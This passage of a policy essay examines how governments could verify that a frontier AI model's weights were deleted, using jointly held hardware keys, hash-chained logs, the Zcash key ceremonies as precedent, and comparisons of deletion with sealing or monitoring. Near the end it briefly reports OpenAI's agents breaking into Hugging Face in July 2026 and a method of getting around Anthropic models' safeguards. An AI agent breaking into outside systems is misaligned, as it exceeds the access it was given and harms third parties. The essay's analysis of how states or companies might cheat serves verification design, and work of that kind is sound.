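In step 1, the roles could resemble those at IANA's ceremonies, except that each government would send its own staff. It would also be better for each holder to use an HSM from its own country. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya assumes that a state should never trust a digital chip made elsewhere, even after inspecting it. Under that assumption, a jointly trusted HSM would be very hard to build, but here each government has to trust only its own. Each government could keep its HSM on its own territory, where nobody else could seize it, and exchange short messages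 with the cluster.

The cluster needs stronger isolation than an ordinary data centre. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) specifies "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks in which developers can train, run and study a model. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only authorised software. It has no direct network connection to other enclaves, and large transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The standard treats training across several sites as an open question, and a cluster under jointly held keys would face the same difficulty.

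The holders would also need their own guards and cameras inside, because an owner with physical access may be able to read weights in a chip's memory despite confidential computing (*CloakLM*, 2026). Computing infrastructure that rival states both trust is "a tall order", according to Scher and Thiergart. One idea they discuss is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version within two years and fit it to existing chips.

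For step 4, engineers could borrow from *Tessera* (2026), a design for chips in small devices. The developer encrypts a model's key together with a hash of the approved program, so that only one chip can decrypt them. A protected part of the chip checks that the program requesting the key matches the hash. It then passes the key straight to the decryption circuit, where the main processor can't read it. *Tessera* uses RSA to deliver the key, so a deletion scheme would have to replace RSA with a method that resists quantum computers.

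There would be too many requests to hold a ceremony for each one. If 1,000 racks served the model and each restarted once a week, every holder's HSM would have to handle 52,000 requests a year. The HSMs would therefore have to approve requests automatically. Holders could cap the number of requests per day and send inspectors when a rack requested a key unusually often.

The log would link its entries by hashing. If entry i records the time, the checkpoint, the machine and its software, then

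hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

where H is a hash function. Anyone who alters an old entry changes every later hash. Each holder would keep its own copy, and its HSM would refuse to release anything until the other two had signed the new hash. The entries might reveal commercial secrets, such as how often the developer restarts its training runs. Cankaya's system deals with a similar problem by giving the other side only signed hashes. The developer keeps the readable records and has to open a random sample of them in a secure room when challenged.

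At the final ceremony, the holders should act on the same day, so that nobody has months to reconsider. Before erasing its key, each HSM would decrypt a few of the test numbers from step 1 that the other holders choose. Correct results would show that it has the key that protects the model.

### What Zcash did with six secrets

Under this design, a third country could accept the deletion if it trusted any one of the three holders. The best-known precedent for relying on one honest participant is the cryptocurrency Zcash. Its private transactions depend on a set of public numbers, and anyone who had the secret used to produce them could counterfeit coins. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* compares producing the numbers to generating a key pair, publishing one key and destroying the other.

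In October 2016 six people each created one piece of the secret, so that the complete secret never existed. Fortune (2017) reported that some used aliases and that their machines were on several continents. Each participant used a newly bought computer that had never been on a network, removed its radios before switching it on, carried data to and from it on write-once discs, and deleted the piece at the end. A counterfeiter would have needed all six pieces. The organisers linked the messages in a hash chain and published it, so that nobody could change the record unnoticed.

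One participant, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, did his part in a rented car while driving around British Columbia. He kept the laptop in a box lined with aluminium foil, then took it apart and blackened its electronics with a propane torch. Todd argued that some participants should destroy their computers and others should preserve theirs, because destroying a computer also destroys any evidence of an attack. The holders of a model's keys could follow the same advice, since one destroyed key is enough. One holder could crush its HSM while another erased its HSM and kept it for examination.

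Electric Coin Company concedes that it can't prove the ceremony was honest, since all six participants could have staged it as a "stage-magic trick". Todd went further and withdrew his account. He explained in a later talk, *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, that all six computers had run the same software, which nobody had properly audited. It included hundreds of megabytes of ready-made programs and a compiler released only the day before. Tampering with any one part of it could have exposed all six secrets, so he no longer regarded the participants as independent. This is a clear case of the common cause in the table above, though it doesn't show that anyone stole the secret.

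Zcash's next ceremonies addressed part of the problem. The 2016 method required organisers to fix the participants in advance. *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, 2017) described a method without that requirement. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* reports that Powers of Tau, which ran from November 2017 to April 2018, accepted 87 contributions, and that a follow-up ceremony accepted more than 90. Each ceremony needed only one honest contribution to be secure. Participants used many kinds of hardware and operating system, and one wrote an independent version of the software. Participants could also check that the final result included their contribution.

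Even if each of 87 independent participants had a 90% chance of keeping their secret instead of destroying it, the chance that all of them kept theirs would be only about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who doubted the others could also join and destroy their own secret.

A model's keys are much harder to handle in this way because their holders would have to use them thousands of times over several years. The Zcash participants needed their secrets only during the ceremony. In 2016 they held them for a weekend, and in later ceremonies each participant could finish and leave while others carried on. Adding an honest participant to the Zcash ceremony had almost no downside, whereas each extra holder of a necessary key could lose it, and the model with it, or withhold it to shut the model down. Zcash also had no equivalent of plaintext weights, which can be used without the keys.

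The two cases are more alike in their incentives. Todd contrasted Zcash with the DNSSEC root: a thief would struggle to turn the DNSSEC key into money, while anyone with the Zcash secret could create coins. A government could use a hidden model almost as directly. Zcash's organisers hoped to add a way to measure the total number of coins, which would expose large-scale counterfeiting, but no comparable public total would reveal a hidden model.

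### Could a cheat get around the design?

The owner's government might secretly keep a copy of its own key. That copy would be useless once the rival had destroyed its key, so the rival wouldn't have to look for it. Other countries would have more to worry about, because the two rivals might agree to preserve each other's models. The neutral holder is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if neither rival can bribe or threaten it.

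A hidden copy of a data key is far more dangerous, because it would still open its checkpoint after the holders had destroyed their own keys. Giving each checkpoint its own data key limits the damage to one checkpoint, but a late checkpoint is practically the finished model. Inspectors could use the log to see which machines had received a data key and when, but not whether one of those machines had passed it on.

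Someone might also substitute a device. At the destruction ceremony, a holder could bring an empty HSM and leave the real one at home, but the empty one would fail the test because it couldn't decrypt the test numbers without the key. A second HSM with the same key would pass, though again the other holders are protected by having destroyed their own HSMs. Inside the cluster, the owner could swap an approved rack for one that leaks data. A valid signature would be weak evidence on its own, because researchers have already broken some chips' attestation. Guards and serial numbers could show that nobody had replaced a rack since the inspection, but not that its chips were trustworthy to begin with.

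A biased random number generator would do less harm here than in an ordinary HSM, because the data key combines numbers from each holder's HSM. Suppose the owner's HSM always contributes 1011, and the rival's HSM contributes 0110, chosen at random. Their XOR is 1101, which someone who knows only the owner's number can't predict. The data key is therefore unpredictable if at least one holder's numbers are unpredictable and the HSMs generate their parts without access to one another's. To ensure this independence, every HSM could publish a hash of its part before any part is sent.

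The holders would still need different random number generators, or one flaw could affect them all. CoinDesk's *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste* (2018) reported that two participants in Powers of Tau built their own from a Geiger tube and slightly radioactive graphite from the Chernobyl reactor. Todd regarded such displays as security theatre when nobody had checked the rest of the system. For a model, the rest of the system includes the cluster's software, which could ignore the holders' random numbers and encrypt the weights with a key the owner already knew.

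The holders could detect this by having a second machine, inside the same walls, encrypt the checkpoint again with d and compare the result with the file on disk. If the log fixes every other input to the cipher, only one ciphertext is correct, so the server can't hide a key in it. At 10 gigabytes a second, checking a 12-terabyte checkpoint would take 20 minutes, so the holders could check every checkpoint. A memory fault could also cause a mismatch. Cankaya recommends that the parties agree beforehand on how to investigate such anomalies, so that a cheater can't pass off tampering as a malfunction and an honest error doesn't end the agreement.

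The owner might instead forge an inventory. Leaving a rack off the list would achieve little, because the HSMs would not send it any key parts, and the owner couldn't rewrite the log without changing the other holders' copies. But a small recording device hidden inside an approved rack would appear in neither the list nor the log, and every release to that rack would look normal. Inspectors would have to open the rack to find the device, and they would have to control everything that left the building to stop it from sending out the 32-byte key.

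Someone who wants to keep a model has to copy one data key only once, and 1,000 racks restarting every week would give them 52,000 chances a year. Cankaya argues that verification is easier when a cheat needs to stay secret, because the cheat has to succeed every time while inspectors have to catch it only once. That argument applies less well to copying a key than to a hidden training run that lasts for months.

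## How much must be in place before training starts?

Destroying a key shows that a model is gone only if every usable copy of its weights ever made stayed inside the scheme. A copy is usable if someone could run the model from it, which includes plaintext weights and encrypted weights whose data key someone has kept. This condition is hard to meet mainly because it covers every copy ever made, and even flawless controls can't show where files went before the developer introduced them.

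A company can usually repair a security lapse by closing the gap and checking what was taken, but copying a file leaves nothing missing. Even a short lapse is enough, since someone could copy a large model in half an hour and write down a key in a minute or two. If nobody outside the company was watching at the time, the company's own log is the only evidence of what happened.

### When the record has to begin

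The damage from a gap in the record depends on how far training had gone when the gap occurred. The weights change throughout training, so a copy taken on the fifth day does not include what the model learned later.

Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10^24 FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP at a steady pace over 90 days. The first 1% of the computation takes about 22 hours. A copy kept from those hours would be a model that the treaty allows anyone to train. Finishing its training would take another 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors who monitor AI chips should be able to notice a computation of that size.

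Strictly, then, the scheme has to be working before the run crosses the threshold, which may be slightly after it starts, but a developer would gain little by waiting. If the parties later lowered the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24, a previously harmless copy would become illegal, and Miotti's draft treaty anticipates such reductions. Developers also often start a new model from the weights of an old one. The first checkpoint then already contains all the earlier training, so the record has to go back to the start of the old model's training.

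A developer can fix an early gap by starting again with new random weights. If the 90-day run costs $500 million, restarting after one day wastes less than $6 million. Restarting after 60 days wastes $333 million, and few developers would agree to it. IANA abandons any new key whose custody is in doubt, but applying that rule to a model would be far more expensive.

### Five degrees of adoption

A developer could adopt the scheme in part. Five degrees seem worth comparing, and each includes the protections of those before it:

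1. **Encrypted storage.** The developer encrypts its weight files and manages the keys itself.
2. **Audited keys.** From some later date, HSMs hold the master keys and auditors check them regularly.
3. **Encryption from the first checkpoint.** Auditors watch the developer create the master key before training, and only ciphertext ever reaches a disk.
4. **Enclosed cluster.** Plaintext weights exist only inside a sealed and monitored group of machines.
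5. **Joint custody.** Rival governments hold some of the keys, and their witnesses are present from key generation onwards.

Whether destroying the keys later would show that the weights are gone also depends on who might have kept a copy. A careless insider, such as a researcher, might save a checkpoint to a workstation and forget about it. A company might want to keep a valuable product despite the law. A state could keep a copy with help from the company, the guards and perhaps the chip manufacturer. The table gives rough judgements because nobody has tested these arrangements.

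| Degree | Evidence against a careless insider's copy | Evidence against a company's copy | Evidence against a state's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Weak: forgotten plaintext files may survive | The company's word | None |
| Audited keys | Fair for the period since audits began | Weak: the listed HSMs no longer hold the key | Almost none |
| Encryption from the first checkpoint | Strong | Fair: someone would have had to take plaintext or a data key from a running server | Weak: the state can control the servers |
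| Enclosed cluster | Very strong | Strong, if the monitors don't answer to the company | Weak, if the state's own staff do the monitoring |
| Joint custody | Very strong | Very strong | Fair to strong: the state would have had to deceive foreign inspectors on the spot |

The costs rise at different points:

| Degree | Speed | Money | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | No noticeable loss | Very little | Nothing revealed |
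| Audited keys | No noticeable loss | A few HSMs and regular audits | Auditors see records of the keys |
| Encryption from the first checkpoint | Seconds per checkpoint, but researchers can't copy files freely | Some months of engineering | Auditors learn when the developer trains and how often it saves |
| Enclosed cluster | Perhaps 10% slower, with all experiments inside | New enclosures, guards and possibly buildings | Monitors see the machines and the network |
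| Joint custody | As above, plus stoppages when a holder's HSM is unavailable | Several sets of HSMs and resident foreign staff | A rival learns the size, timing and location of the run |

Encrypting checkpoints is quick because many machines share the work. If 1,000 servers share a 12-terabyte checkpoint, each has 12 gigabytes to encrypt, which takes six seconds at 2 gigabytes a second. The 10% figure for an enclosed cluster is less certain. Gekker and colleagues suggest a performance loss of less than 10% as a target for their proposed secure weight module, and training might slow down more than that. At 10%, a 90-day run would take 100 days, and the extra chip time would cost about $56 million on the same assumptions as before.

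Of the steps a company can take, moving from audited keys to encryption from the first checkpoint gives the most value for money. Both need much the same equipment and differ mainly in when the record begins. Mozilla, a browser maker, reached a similar conclusion when it required audits of a certificate authority's key from the key's creation.

The middle degrees can be worth paying for even if a sceptical government objects that anything short of joint custody is worthless against a rival state, an objection the table partly supports. Early encryption limits the number of people who ever had a chance to take a copy. Investigators could closely question 15 administrators with access, but hardly 2,000 employees who could all read the checkpoints. A government also has to know whether its own companies have deleted their models before it can honestly promise a rival that they have.

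The enclosed cluster depends on unproven equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on the powerful chips used for training. These chips give off far more heat than ordinary hardware, so an enclosure has to let heat out without letting intruders in. The paper suggests that an enclosure could erase the weights and keys inside it if it detects tampering. If encrypted checkpoints were stored elsewhere in the cluster, a false alarm would interrupt the work without destroying the model.

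### Models trained before adoption

As of October 2026, every frontier model appears to have been trained before anything like joint custody existed. The scheme cannot work for models whose weights are public. If the weights are private, a government could still gather evidence about their past, starting with a declaration from the developer.

The declaration would list every copy of the weights, every device and backup that had held one, and everyone who had access. Inspectors could pick items from the list and check that they exist, then pick drives from the shelves and check that they are listed, as accountants do with warehouse stock. Random checks are much better at catching carelessness than deliberate hiding, which may involve only one drive. If 1% of the drives at a site held undeclared copies, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).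 If a single drive in 100,000 held one, the same sample would find it only 0.3% of the time.

Inspectors should give more weight to records that the developer made before it had any reason to deceive them. The developer would find it harder to reconcile a false declaration with a routine security inventory from 2025 than with one written for the inspection. Old invoices for storage and backup services could help in the same way.

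Next, the developer could encrypt all its known copies under a new master key. The earlier estimate for a trillion-parameter model had about 1,100 terabytes of weights on disk. A system running at 10 gigabytes a second could re-encrypt them in 31 hours. Cryptographic erase would not be enough for any old drive that had held plaintext, so the developer would have to wipe those drives by other means or crush them.

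Re-encryption does nothing about a copy taken earlier, but it stops the period in doubt from growing. If the developer keeps training the model under the new controls, any hidden copy becomes more outdated. A party might reasonably be more confident that the later version has been deleted than that the original has.

Evidence from people is harder to assess, and the two main studies disagree about it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, agree about the precedents but say it is unclear how effective either measure would be. Interviewers may notice inconsistent stories, for example, but some people lie well. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.

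The studies may differ partly because they consider different kinds of claims. Scher and Thiergart cover a wide range, including claims about chip production and how companies develop models, which many people would know about. But one administrator can copy a file without telling anyone, so Baker and colleagues' caution seems more justified for hidden weights, at least until somebody starts to use the copy.

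Whistleblowers would also need unusual legal protection. A company can promise not to punish staff who report a hidden copy to their own government, but an employee who reported one to a foreign government might be committing espionage. The parties would have to make such reports lawful in both countries, or create an international office to receive them.

Intelligence agencies could look for hidden copies without anyone's permission, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find it hard to check the agencies' conclusions. Methods that account for computing power would add little, because Baker and colleagues designed them to oversee thousands of chips running for months, and copying a file takes almost no computation.

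A short calculation shows how far all this can go. Let P be the probability, before any investigation, that the other side kept a copy, and d the probability that the investigation would expose a copy if there was one. If investigators find nothing, the probability falls to

P′ = P(1 − d) / (1 − Pd)

Suppose P, the probability of a hidden copy before any investigation, is 50%. If a copy exists, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing it, and searches of known sites have a 10% chance. If the four are independent, together they have a 69% chance of exposing the copy, and finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists to 24%. The measures probably aren't independent, because a small group of loyal staff can defeat both interviews and whistleblowing. If those two together have a 30% chance, the probability falls only to 31%. To reach 1%, the investigation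 would need a 99% chance of exposing a hidden copy.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an investigation of the past gives confidence and not proof, because it tests only whether someone would have noticed a copy. That confidence may be enough if both governments already think cheating is unlikely, perhaps because the model is old and its loss would not matter much.

### What European developers' rules require

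The EU has the most detailed public rules on storing weights. Under its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can choose to sign, signatories take several steps to protect unreleased weights:

- They keep an internal registry of every device and location where they store the weights.
- They encrypt the weights in storage and in transit "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security.
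- They keep the encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip inside a computer.
- They decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents when the power goes off.
- They set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and use confidential computing "as appropriate".

A developer that did all this from the start of training would come close to encrypting its weights from the first checkpoint. The registry would also be a useful starting point for a declaration, and the developer might have made it before having a reason to hide anything.

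The code allows much less to be in place before training starts. The full text in *AI Act Documents* lets signatories replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. Staging makes sense for preventing theft because early checkpoints are worth less to a thief. Under a deletion agreement, however, it could leave part of a large run unprotected long after the model had crossed the threshold.

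Outsiders also learn about the measures late. Signatories describe their security in a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time they put the model on the market, when most of the training is over. The code provides for outside security reviews where a developer's own expertise is inadequate, but such a review does not have to trace every key back to its creation. Tracing keys would be harder with TPMs, because each belongs to a single computer. If 1,000 servers can load the model, inspectors might have to examine 1,000 TPMs rather than a handful of HSMs.

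The duty to protect a model ends when the developer publishes its weights or has "securely deleted" them, but the code's list of security measures contains no procedure for showing that a deletion took place. Models less capable than at least one openly downloadable model are exempt. The exemption is reasonable for a law about theft, since a thief could download something better. But a compute cap might oblige a developer to delete an exempt model, and by then the developer might have had no duty for years to encrypt it or track its copies.

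SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that the AI Office can enforce the rules behind the code from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Of the five degrees, the code reaches encrypted storage and includes some features of the higher ones. A developer that fully followed the code would be much better prepared for a deletion agreement than one that had not, but a rival government would still have no independent record of the keys.

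### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have disclosed

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was protecting weights with more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and Anthropic limits outbound data. These controls are meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The two-person rule resembles the separation of roles at IANA's ceremonies, except that no outsider takes part.

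The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a security incident covered in the company's August 2026 risk report. It said that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody took any weights. That may well be true, and the company had good reason to find out, but a verifier would want to see the supporting records and know how long the incident had lasted before Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security, including protection against model theft, among the areas where the company will need to improve its preparedness quickly and dramatically.

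The available statements from OpenAI and Google are more about confidential computing than storage. According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. Anthropic has co-written a white paper on using confidential computing to run finished models. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to the systems that serve users. These projects would move serving towards an enclosed cluster but leave training, and the copies it creates, largely outside.

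A rival government could treat the three developers' published measures as evidence of encrypted storage at best. Some of the measures are features of an enclosed cluster, such as Anthropic's limits on outbound data, but witnesses to a destruction ceremony tomorrow would still have to take the company's word about the past. None of the three appears to have published who generates its master keys, how many backups of those keys exist, or how many unencrypted copies of the weights it made before introducing its current controls. Developers have good security reasons to keep some of this private, but they could show it to inspectors without publishing it.

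### Security levels and the owner

Developers and researchers often measure weight security on a RAND scale that runs from security level 1 (SL-1) to SL-5. Each higher level corresponds to a more capable attacker. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes RAND's 2024 report on weight security as a playbook of 167 measures that recommends decrypting weights only inside a verified enclave.

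Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer would need about a year to reach SL-3, which should stop moderately sophisticated attackers, and two to three years to reach SL-4, which should stop highly sophisticated ones. They estimate that SL-5, which is meant to stop states that can spend a billion dollars on an attack, would take at least five years, even with active support from national security agencies.

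These levels rate how well a developer can keep other people from stealing its weights, not whether the developer has kept a copy itself. A company at SL-5 could give a rival government excellent evidence that nobody had stolen the model without showing that the company had deleted it. High security still helps, because the rival would have fewer possible copies to account for. Giving fewer people access, as RAND emphasizes, would also make later interviews more practical.

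SL-5 may make joint custody harder to arrange. Gekker and colleagues say it requires isolated facilities at secure sites and help from counter-intelligence services, which only a government can provide. A rival would be asking to send inspectors into a building that those services had designed to keep its agents out. Governments would have to plan for foreign inspectors when they design such a site, since adding them later could mean redesigning its security.

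*AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda that contains these estimates, draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth. Neither is among the ten most cost-effective projects. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND arranged independent reviews partly to check for bias.

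The agenda suggests that the secure weight module could help with international verification, since hardware that controls the weights could support promises about who may use a model. The module would be a small enclosed cluster, and rival governments could hold it in joint custody by sharing its keys. Its advantage over present systems is simplicity, since it would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands. Today dozens of components protect the weights, and an attacker who breaks any one of them may be able to read the model.

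The module suits only finished models, so the developer would load the weights after the riskiest period for copying had passed. Many HSMs meet the FIPS 140-3 standard, but it was not written with attacks by states explicitly in mind. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing cases that would resist such attacks would take 18 months to four years. They also warn that no commercial testing service can fully imitate a well-funded state. Each government would presumably want its own specialists to attack a sample module before trusting the rest.

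The agenda's example of continuous checks is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. A deletion agreement could use the same arrangement, with inspectors from the other side.

### Before the next large training run

Some choices must be made before an agreement takes effect, because they determine what evidence will exist by then. The most urgent are who generates the master key, who else holds a key, and how many backups each holder may keep. Gekker and colleagues warn that designers of a secure weight module must settle such questions early. In today's confidential computing systems, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default, so one side's government could end up controlling how they are managed.

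The developer also has to decide where unencrypted weights may exist. If it plans to send the model to a cloud partner or an outside evaluator, their machines must be part of the scheme from the day they receive it. The rules should cover any older weights the training run will start from and any versions researchers will make from the new model.

The parties should also agree in advance on what happens if there is a gap in the record. They might require training to restart if the gap occurs in the first week, and if it comes later, mark the model as one whose deletion nobody can fully verify. A rule written beforehand would be easier to enforce, because after a gap the owner will have a strong reason to call it harmless.

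Estimates of how soon each part could be ready vary widely:

| Part | Rough time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at known sites | Can begin at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Witnessed creation of a master key | About a month with equipment in hand, or a year with a new type of HSM | IANA's experience in 2010 and in 2023–24 |
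| Encryption of every checkpoint | Some months | Judgement, assuming existing HSMs and software |
| Secure processors attached to existing AI chips | Up to two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart's estimate from 2024 |
| Tamper-resistant cases that withstand a state | 18 months to 4 years | Gekker and colleagues |
| Secure weight module | Several years | Gekker and colleagues |
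| Full SL-5 security | At least 5 years | Gekker and colleagues |

Political agreement, especially on admitting a rival's staff, could take longer than any of this. But a developer doesn't need a treaty to create a key in front of independent witnesses, encrypt every checkpoint and log each machine that receives a data key. A company planning a large run for the spring of 2027 could probably do all three in time. It could not obtain a tested enclosure for its training chips by then, so its evidence of deletion would remain weak against a determined state. If the company waited for the enclosure to start the record, it would have no better evidence about the 2027 model than about the models it has already trained.

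## What would an international agreement gain from key destruction over the alternatives?

Even with joint custody from the first checkpoint, key destruction gives a government only fair to strong evidence that a rival state has deleted a model. Before adopting it, governments would want to know whether another way of retiring a model would serve them better. They could seal the encrypted weights under joint custody so that no party can use them alone, leave the weights with their owner and monitor the computers able to run them, or destroy the drives and tapes that hold the weights.

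### Four ways to retire a model

| Method | What inspectors can verify | Can the parties reverse it? | Who is exposed if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the keys | The listed HSMs and backups no longer hold the key | Only by retraining | The honest side, which faces a hidden model after giving up its own |
| Seal the weights | Nobody has used the holders' keys since sealing | Yes, within hours if enough holders agree | The rival, if the owner has a hidden copy; the owner, if a holder loses its key |
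| Monitor the computers | Which models ran on known chips | Yes, at once | The rival and other countries, though each side still has its own model |
| Destroy the storage media | Particular drives no longer work | Only by retraining, or from an undeclared copy | The honest side, as with keys |

A plaintext copy that someone made earlier would defeat every method except monitoring. Monitoring detects use rather than possession, so it could catch someone running a hidden copy, but only on a monitored chip.

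The MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored any group of chips no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, puts the weights of the leading open models at about 1 terabyte. A hidden copy of that size would fit in the memory of an unmonitored group, with about 280 gigabytes to spare. Lowering the limit would help, but inspectors would then have to visit many more owners of small computers.

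Inspectors can see that a drive has been crushed, so they don't have to trust an HSM's firmware. But crushing destroys only one drive at a time and misses any that the owner hasn't declared. If the weights were always encrypted, crushing the drives adds little to destroying the keys. Crushing is more useful for drives that once held plaintext. The MIRI draft's rules for certifying the destruction of AI chips would be a reasonable model for destroying those drives, including the ban on salvaging or reselling parts without permission.

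Sealing needs the same equipment and custody record as key destruction, but the holders store their keys at the end instead of erasing them. Parties could therefore seal a model now and decide later whether to delete it.

### What the main studies say about weights

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have written more about keeping weights in place than about destroying them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that reliably confining a model's weights to the data centre where the developer trained it would take one to five years, and note that the security would have to stop insiders who work for the country running the site. They also suggest restricting nearly all AI chips to approved models, which might take two to six years, but they think this would probably fail for a model that could run on consumer hardware. They mention "unlearning", which means retraining a model to remove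 dangerous knowledge, but they consider current techniques insufficient, and the model would still exist.

In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose hardware controls that could prove a computer had only ever loaded an agreed set of models. Inspectors could use that proof to confirm that nobody had run a retired model on that computer. They estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, while broader coverage would take one to three years of intense work.

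Harack and colleagues also sketch a more speculative scheme for AI in weapons. Both sides would encrypt a model and install it in a facility that both had inspected, so that nobody, including the model's owner, could copy it to other hardware. Harack and colleagues see the lack of software updates as a major drawback. Missing updates would hardly matter for a model that nobody was meant to use, so the scheme might suit a sealed model better than a weapon.

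One rule that Baker and colleagues consider in the RAND working paper would have a state halt development or large-scale deployment of a model while the risks are unmanageable. Verifiers would look for new versions of the model and new outputs from it, so the weights could stay in storage. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even on a small scale. They think two of their six verification layers, chip security features and devices that intercept data between chips, might be able to show that all copies of a model remain contained.

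None of these three studies appears to contain a procedure for verifying that a state has deleted a model. MIRI's 2026 summary of Scher and Thiergart's report doesn't address deletion either. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures against the spread of powerful models, such as securing the weights and building models that run only on particular hardware. It also notes that authorities could prevent their spread by banning anyone from training them.

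Barnett calls deletion "an unsolved problem", partly because training leaves behind many copies of the weights. Even if a developer kept tamper-proof logs throughout, it might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from its own hardware, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Encrypting the weights from the first checkpoint addresses the copies on disk well, but it does not prevent extraction from a running chip. Barnett's minimum response to a catastrophically dangerous model is to monitor what the developer runs and watch for weights leaving its sites. A government that accepted a key destruction would be wise to do the same.

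### The case for irreversible destruction

The strongest reason to destroy a model rather than seal it is that getting it back would take much longer. A sealed model could be running again within hours if its holders agreed to open it or one government seized enough of the keys. After a successful deletion, the owner would have to train the model again. With the 90-day training run assumed earlier, other countries would have about three months to notice and respond.

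That delay compares well with the warning states might get from a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a party give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A state that secretly broke a seal would give no notice.

A seal also has to hold for as long as the agreement lasts. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody would break it, the chance over 20 years would be 18% (1 − 0.99^20). A new government might regret its predecessor's promise, or two rivals might even agree to unseal their models together, leaving every other country exposed. Destroying the keys removes these possibilities and the need to keep paying for guards.

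Ordinary users of AI would benefit too. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Deleting the weights would therefore spare the owners of small clusters from being monitored, though this depends heavily on whether the deletion is credible.

### What the owner would lose

A state that deletes its model has nothing to fall back on if the other side cheats. Cankaya applies a rule from cryptography to this kind of problem: cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Deletion weakens deterrence because a hidden copy is hard to detect and becomes more valuable once nobody else has a comparable model. With a 5% chance of detection, the loss from getting caught would have to be more than 20 times the gain. A state that cheated under a monitoring agreement would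 gain less, since the honest side would still have its model.

Whether sealing a model provides insurance against cheating depends on who holds the keys. If opening the model requires every key, a government that has cheated can withhold its own and prevent the honest side from recovering its model. The parties could instead let the owner and a neutral holder open the model together after an agreed finding of cheating, but the rival would then have to trust the neutral holder not to help the owner without good cause.

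Irreversible deletion is also a poor fit for agreements that states expect to leave. Finke observes that most proposed limits on AI development are meant to end eventually. None of the earlier arms and environmental treaties in Finke's survey sets conditions for ending the whole treaty, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a state withdraw by citing extraordinary events. A state that had destroyed its keys could withdraw, but it wouldn't get its model back. The other parties might welcome that, but it would make some states reluctant to sign.

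Governments can also make mistakes or act on incomplete evidence, and key destruction can't be undone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes in detail the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the models, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the flaw was narrow and already known. After it trained a classifier to block the method, access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back in use worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Whoever was right, Anthropic couldn't have restored the models if the government had ordered it to destroy the keys.

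Deletion would also take old models away from researchers, who use them to study how abilities and faults develop from one generation to the next and may need a particular model to investigate an accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company and outside investigators did not publish their main reports until 26 August. If OpenAI had deleted the model in July, investigators would still have had the logs, but they could not have rerun the agents to test an explanation. Perez surveyed 40 sets of rules and guidelines on AI and found that none fully specifies what must be preserved when somebody stops a system.

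Some developers have promised to keep their models. Anthropic, for example, committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A treaty enacted in national law would presumably override such a promise. Sealing the weights instead of deleting them would let the company keep its promise, and might be a reasonable compromise for a model that researchers still wanted to study under supervision. If a model could do catastrophic harm just by running, its research value would have to be very high to justify the risk of keeping it.

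### Who destroys first?

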